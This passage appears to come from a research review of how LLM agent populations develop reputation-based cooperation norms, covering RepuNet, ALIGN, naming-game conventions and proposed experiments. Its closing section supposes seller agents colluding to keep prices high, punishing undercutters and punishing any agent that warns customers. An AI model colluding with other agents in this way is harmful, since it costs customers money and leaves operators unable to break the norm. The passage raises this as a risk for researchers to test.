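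The agents played three scenarios. The first was a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, residents decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving program that inconvenienced them but helped the community. In the third, an investor gave money to a trustee, the money doubled, and the trustee either kept to the agreed split or broke it. Ren and colleagues ran each scenario five times and removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table gives the average cooperation rate over the last five rounds.

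| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy program | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added only two to four points to reputation, which is within the margins of error. With links, agents can return to partners they know, so they can rely on direct reciprocity and hardly need to hear about strangers. RepuNet is therefore weak evidence on whether gossip can sustain indirect reciprocity. ALIGN tests that better, because no pair meets twice.

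Ren and colleagues also found that about 90% of the gossip in the energy scenario was positive, and they contrast this with people's gossip. But about 85% of the agents' decisions in that scenario were cooperative by the end, so agents that praised everyone who joined and criticized everyone who didn't would produce nearly the same share of positive gossip.

Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet relies on altruistic agents placed in the population by the researchers. Ten of the 20 agents are indeed described as altruistic or community-minded, and the other ten as self-interested. But the altruists alone can't explain the results. Without reputation or gossip, the same mixture cooperated 9% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, so even the altruists must have cooperated in less than a fifth of their decisions. With the full system, cooperation averaged 93%, so the self-interested agents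 must have cooperated at least 86% of the time if all agents played equally often. The true figure could be lower if other agents cut off the defectors and they played less as a result.

The objection leaves open whether a population made up only of self-interested agents would start cooperating. The researchers also supplied much of the assessment norm, because their prompts instruct agents to judge reputations, including their own, by trustworthiness, competence and "pro-sociality", the inclination to help others. Regular self-assessment on those terms might encourage cooperation even if nobody else knew the result. A control could test this by keeping the self-assessments but hiding all reputations from other agents.

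### Who speaks

In ALIGN, the recipient must gossip after every donation, while RepuNet's agents gossip only if they choose to. Voluntary gossip may leave out ordinary favours and so give a distorted picture of how agents behave. The recipient is also the only witness in ALIGN, so no one else can confirm or contradict its report. Researchers could let one or two bystanders see each donation and vary how many of them report, much as Sommerfeld and colleagues gave people several statements about one person.

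### Who hears

All agents read the same log in ALIGN, but a RepuNet agent gossips to one listener at a time, so opinions can diverge. *Gossip in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Wu, Balliet and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with an intermediate design, run in 39 sessions with 240 people. Person A divided some money with person B, and B could then send an evaluation of A to person C, who was about to play a trust game with A. With AI agents, this design takes three model calls, and the researcher can replace B's message to see how C responds.

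A complete log becomes too long for a prompt as the population grows. Zhu and colleagues suggest retrieving only the messages about the current partner. This would push agents towards image scoring, because a donor who learns that Mira refused Petra would no longer see the reports about Petra. Retrieval should also return messages about the agents the partner refused.

### Whether lying pays

Agents gain nothing by lying in ALIGN, so the experiments don't show how honest they would be if they did. A researcher could test this by letting only the richest half of the agents survive, as Vallinder and Hughes did. Falsely accusing a rival would then lower the rival's chances of survival and raise the accuser's.

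A few false reports can greatly reduce cooperation, depending on the readers' norm. Suppose recipients report every refusal truthfully but falsely accuse one helper in ten, and donors refuse anyone whose latest report is bad. Under image scoring, a donor who refuses a falsely accused agent also gets a bad report. The share of donors who help then falls from 100% on the first turn to 90%, 81% and 73% on the next three. If readers excuse refusals of agents with bad reports, the share stays at about 90%. Researchers should therefore measure how often reports are true, separately for favours and refusals, and how readers treat an agent that refused somebody with a bad report.

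### Whether speaking costs

Agents lose no payoff by sending messages in either system. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* points out that gossip takes people little effort but carries some risk, because the target may find out who the speaker was. In ALIGN's game, if reporting reduced an agent's payoff at all, an agent that cared only about its own payoff would stay silent, because the recipient will never meet the donor again and gains nothing from warning others. If everyone did so, the log would be empty and donors would have no reason to help. This is the second-order free-rider problem again, with reports in place of refusals.

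Some models might report anyway. In their reflections, ALIGN agents said they praised and criticised others to support a norm that would benefit them later, although one message changes little for its writer. A simple test is to make messages optional and charge 0, 0.1 or 0.5 units for each. Since a favour is worth 5 units, the group as a whole would benefit from paying any of these prices.

Researchers should also run each of these variations with the wrong-agent control from the previous section, which keeps the notice about gossip but shows donors messages about a different agent from their recipient.

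## Deciding whether a cooperating population has a norm

Researchers who report that a norm has emerged are claiming that the group's members help because of what they expect of one another. The wrong-agent control doesn't establish this. If help collapses when donors see another agent's record, the agents were responding to reputation, but each may have learned that response in training, in which case it would have behaved the same way in any group.

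### What makes a rule a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave an exact definition in her book *The Grammar of Society*. Bicchieri (2005), in *The Rules We Live By*, its opening chapter, considers situations like the donation game, where people can gain together but each has a reason to hold back. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough members

- know that the rule exists and applies to the situation, and
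- prefer to follow it on condition that enough others follow it (their empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (their normative expectation).

Bicchieri counts people as norm followers even if they comply only when others might also reward or punish them. An agent that helps to protect its reputation can therefore be following a norm.

A norm can exist even when nobody is seen to follow it. Bicchieri cites a 1972 study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired their leaking roofs at night to avoid offers of help that they would have to repay. An observer counting favours would have found few, even though the duty to reciprocate shaped what the Ik did.

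A shared habit is not a norm if people's behavior doesn't depend on what others do. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter because each of them is cold, whatever the others wear. Similarly, if every agent runs on a model trained to help strangers, they will all help, but this doesn't make helping a norm. GPT-4o mini may be such a case, since it kept helping in Zhu and colleagues' experiments when helping could not benefit it.

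Following a convention is in each person's own interest when others follow it. A driver who expects others to keep right wants to keep right too, without any sense of duty. In the donation game, by contrast, a donor who expects everyone else to help can still save c by refusing.

Nobody has to settle whether language models have beliefs in order to apply this definition. Bicchieri allows beliefs and preferences to be dispositions to act in certain ways under certain circumstances, so a researcher can change the circumstances and watch. Suppose the rule is to help anyone with a good reputation, and the recipient has one. The researcher varies what the agent learns about the other agents:

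| The other agents | Trained disposition | Imitation | Social norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rule and expect others to | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Follow the rule but don't expect others to | Helps | Helps | Refuses |
| Expect others to follow it but don't themselves | Helps | Refuses | Refuses |
| Neither follow nor expect it | Helps | Refuses | Refuses |

An agent that does whatever its prompt hints at would also produce the pattern in the last column. Researchers can make this less likely by showing the agent the others' donations and comments instead of a one-sentence summary.

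*Behavior is Not Enough* took the more direct approach of asking agents for their expectations. Twelve agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds in groups of four, each deciding how many of its 10 tokens to contribute. After every round, each agent privately reported which contribution it thought was typical and which was socially acceptable. In the version without discussion or choice of partners, the standard deviation of their answers about the typical contribution fell from 0.74 tokens in the first three rounds to 0.32 in the last three. For the acceptable contribution it fell from 0.84 to 0.49, so the agents agreed more closely on what others did than on what they ought to do.

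There are two problems with treating these answers as evidence of a norm. First, the agents reported their own standards. Bicchieri and Sontuoso's *Game theoretic accounts of norms* calls a normative expectation a second-order belief, which here means a belief about the standards of others. Second, asking the questions changed the agents' behaviour. The agents saw their own answers again before the next contribution, and asking raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens, depending on the model.

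### Five tests

In a donation game, five tests together would make a good case for a norm:

| Test | Result that would support a norm |
|---|---|
| Does help depend on reputation? | Donors help good recipients more often than bad ones at the same cost, but not when they see another agent's record |
| Do agents judge others by the rule they act on? | An agent's verdicts and its donations fit the same assessment norm |
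| Does the rule survive the replacement of members? | Agents that never met the founders follow it, and agents of the same model outside the population don't |
| Does the rule resist newcomers? | Agents that always refuse earn less than members, and agents that always help don't become common enough to let refusers in |
| Can populations of the same model settle on different rules? | Populations with identical instructions end up with different rules, and newcomers adopt the local one |

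The evidence is strongest that cooperation depends on reputation. Jung and colleagues measured a reputation gradient in single rounds, and Zhu and colleagues saw agents withdraw help from an agent that always defected. Vallinder and Hughes did not run the wrong-agent control, so their evidence comes mainly from the strategies the agents wrote.

Researchers have usually studied either judging or acting. Pires and colleagues collected only verdicts, and Vallinder and Hughes collected only donations. ALIGN's agents both donate and publish judgements, so its logs could be used to compare the two. *Behavior is Not Enough* comes closest to making this comparison. Its agents gave lower marks to those who contributed less than their groupmates, and moved their own contributions towards their stated standard. If the standard was one token above an agent's last contribution, the next contribution rose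 by about 0.2 tokens. Part of that rise could be chance, because an unusually low contribution widens the gap and tends to be followed by a higher one. With the last contribution held constant, the effect shrank to about 0.13 tokens. GPT-4o mini showed no effect, and it named no standard in a quarter of its answers.

In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, generosity survived the replacement of members in three of the five Claude populations. But the strategies changed greatly over the generations, so it is unclear whether any one rule persisted. All the newcomers also ran on the same model, so a generous disposition from training could explain why generosity survived. A stricter test would give newcomers no written advice, let them learn only from play, and compare them with agents of the same model that start outside the population.

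Zhu and colleagues' constant defector, an agent that never helps, is the clearest test of resistance to newcomers. *Behavior is Not Enough* replaced four of its 12 agents with newcomers whose standard was half the community's. When the replacement came after 20 rounds, the gap between the newcomers and the other agents nearly closed within five rounds. When it came after 10 rounds, some of the gap remained. These newcomers gave up their low standard, so they are a much weaker test than the constant defector.

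None of the reputation experiments with language models described here let unconditional helpers spread through an established population and then added refusers. The refusers need to enter after the helpers have had time to spread, because refusing is advantageous only once the share of discriminators has fallen far enough. Wei and colleagues' findings suggest that cooperation could break down in such an experiment. They conclude that current language models are too forgiving as judges of reputation and can be unreliable at preventing exploitation in the long run.

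Populations of the same model, such as Claude, have differed in how much they helped, but nobody has shown that they followed different rules. To show that, researchers would have to infer the norm separately in each of many populations. Even if ten all settled on the same rule, the share of populations that would settle on a different one could still be as high as 26%.

### Conventions in a naming game

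The best evidence that populations of one model can settle on different rules comes from a naming game. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) drew random pairs from a population of 24 agents running on the same model. Each agent in a pair chose a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent saw only the results of its last five meetings. The prompt described a game with one partner, without mentioning a population.

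The agents nevertheless agreed on a single letter. Three of the four models did so within about 15 rounds of the whole population, and Llama 2 took longer. Llama 3 populations also agreed when they had 200 agents, and when they could choose from all 26 letters.

When the only options were the letters Q and M, individual agents of every model chose each letter about equally often on their first move, but populations did not settle on each equally often. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. They also tested how stable each convention was by starting with full agreement on one letter and adding committed agents that always played the other. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert everyone else.

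| Model | Populations that settled on M and on Q | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 and 0 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 and 0 | 10 of 24 (42%) | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 and 14 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 and 4 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 populations that started on Q switched to M without any committed agents. This bias toward M comes from how agents react to mixed histories. After playing Q against M and then M against Q, a Llama 3.1 agent played M 55% of the time. After the mirror-image history, it played Q 15% of the time. The two figures would have matched if the agents had treated the letters alike. Testing agents only on their first move would not have revealed the bias.

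Claude's split of 26 to 14 could come from a fair coin (p ≈ 0.08), so the evidence of bias is weaker for Claude than for the other models. Whether populations of one model agree depends on the letters offered as well as on the model. Llama 3 populations always chose M over Q but split 24 to 16 between F and J.

The tipping shares are hard to explain by payoffs. An agent that knew a share s of its partners played the new letter would expect to earn 100s − 50(1 − s) by switching and 100(1 − s) − 50s by staying, so it should switch once s passes one half. The observed shares range from 2% to 67%, and seem to reflect how strongly each model is biased towards a letter and how quickly it drops one that fails. Experiments with people have found a tipping share of about 25%.

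### Why a name is weaker evidence than a favour

Once everybody says M, an agent that says Q scores 150 points less than it would by saying M, so nobody has to enforce the convention. In the donation game, an agent that refuses to donate gains immediately and loses something later only if others enforce the norm.

An agent can follow a naming convention by guessing its partner's next letter. To follow a norm of helping, it has to give something up, keep track of who refused to help whom, and treat those who refused differently. In Bicchieri's terms, a convention coordinates people who already want to match each other, while a social norm has to make them want to. The naming game shows that agents can agree on one of several equally good options without a leader. Agents would also need that ability to establish a norm that requires sacrifice, but the game cannot show that they would make sacrifices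 to uphold it.

### Whether agents replay what they have read

The risk that a model recognises a published game and repeats the known answer also affects claims that a population has a norm. The agents might cooperate because each of them learned the expected answer in training.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that an observer of the naming game cannot tell agents that form a convention from agents that reproduce what they know about such games. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled any known theory, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would end. Most of the models recognised it as a coordination game and knew that they should repeat a successful choice. Fewer predicted that everyone would converge.

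In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that the models misidentified the game. When asked, every model they tested described the game as having a single partner. The textbook advice for a game with one partner is to stick with the first letter that works, which in a population would leave different pairs stuck on different letters. They add that a model following a memorised script to a fixed ending would not let a committed minority overturn an established letter.

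The reply is convincing about which letter a population chooses. Training text may explain why agents try to match, but it can hardly explain why 26 populations of Claude agents settled on M and 14 on Q. But the reply depends on the letters being interchangeable, and helping and refusing are not. Flint Ashery and colleagues deliberately avoided games with a best strategy or a famous human result. In informal trials with one such game, the ultimatum game, most models' explanations cited the published literature as the basis for their choices. The objection is therefore stronger against experiments on indirect reciprocity than against the naming game.

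Learning programs not trained on text offer a partial check. In *The Reciprocity Gradient*, Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) trained a single learner in a donation game using only its own payoff. Its opponents followed fixed rules modelled on simple standing and stern judging. The learner worked out when to help and how to rate others, and earned 99% of the payoff from full cooperation. Four common learning methods ended up treating everyone alike whenever the task called for discrimination. So an agent can learn from payoffs alone to follow a reputation norm that others already hold. Starting a norm is harder, and Lin and colleagues cite 2021 work by Anastassacos and colleagues in which cooperation among learners did not arise unless some agents played a fixed strategy or there was an extra reward.

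Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that no model can have read about, but they admit how difficult that is. It may be easier to keep the donation game and make the norm unfamiliar. Suppose donors can help in two ways, X and Y, each costing the donor 1 and giving the recipient 5. The researcher starts ten populations of the same model:

1. In five populations, a quarter of the agents are founders who help only recipients whose last act was to give X. In the other five, the founders help only those who last gave Y.
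2. Ordinary agents, who have not been told any rule, gradually replace the founders and then everybody who met them.
3. The remaining agents each decide whether to help a recipient who last gave X and one who last gave Y.

If the agents are replaying the familiar rule of helping the helpful, they will treat the two recipients alike in all ten populations. If each population has formed its own norm, its agents will help one recipient and refuse the other, and which one they help will depend on what their founders did. If each population picked up one of the two rules at random, all ten would match their founders about once in a thousand experiments. The researcher can then clear one agent's memory and move it to a population with the opposite rule. An agent with the conditional preference that Bicchieri describes should adopt the new rule after watching some play.

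An agent might adopt its group's norm because human writing has taught it to go along with its group. No experiment on a model trained on human text can rule that out, and much the same is true of people. Barrie and Törnberg point out that economics students, who have read about coordination games, are more likely to reach the equilibrium in them. The experiment can, however, distinguish an agent that carries one particular norm everywhere from an agent that learns the norm of the group it is in.

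### When a norm of mutual help works against people

The theory of indirect reciprocity applies equally to agents whose favours harm nobody and agents that collude against people. If each favour also harms people outside the group by an amount k, discriminators still keep defectors out when q > c/b, because k does not enter the agents' payoffs.

Suppose Petra and Oskar each have an agent that sells goods for them online. Petra's agent helps Oskar's by not undercutting its price. This costs Petra 1 in lost sales and earns Oskar 5, while customers lose 6. The two sellers together gain 4, but sellers and customers together lose 2. If the other sellers' agents treat undercutting as a refusal to help, an agent that lowers its price gets a bad reputation and the others start undercutting it, so every mechanism that protects a beneficial norm would also protect this harmful one.

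A collusive norm that passed the tests for replacement and for resistance to newcomers would be especially hard to remove, because an operator could not break it by swapping in one honest agent. Bicchieri observes that harmful norms are hard to eliminate once established. People may keep following a norm that most of them privately dislike, because each mistakes the others' compliance for approval. Agents that read a public log full of praise for high prices could make the same mistake.

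Researchers can test whether agents ignore harm to third parties by adding to the donation game a customer who loses k whenever one agent helps another. If agents help as often at k = 6 as at k = 0, they are ignoring the harm. Researchers can also let one agent warn the customer and see whether the others then refuse to help that agent. If they do, the population is punishing honesty towards people.

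The studies described here all used games that researchers set up, so we cannot infer from them whether agents on commercial platforms already reward or punish one another by reputation. High prices alone would not be enough evidence, because agents running on the same model might all choose the same high price independently. An investigator would need logs of what each agent knew about the others, and would have to check whether sellers that had lost nothing to an undercutting agent treated it worse after learning what it had done.
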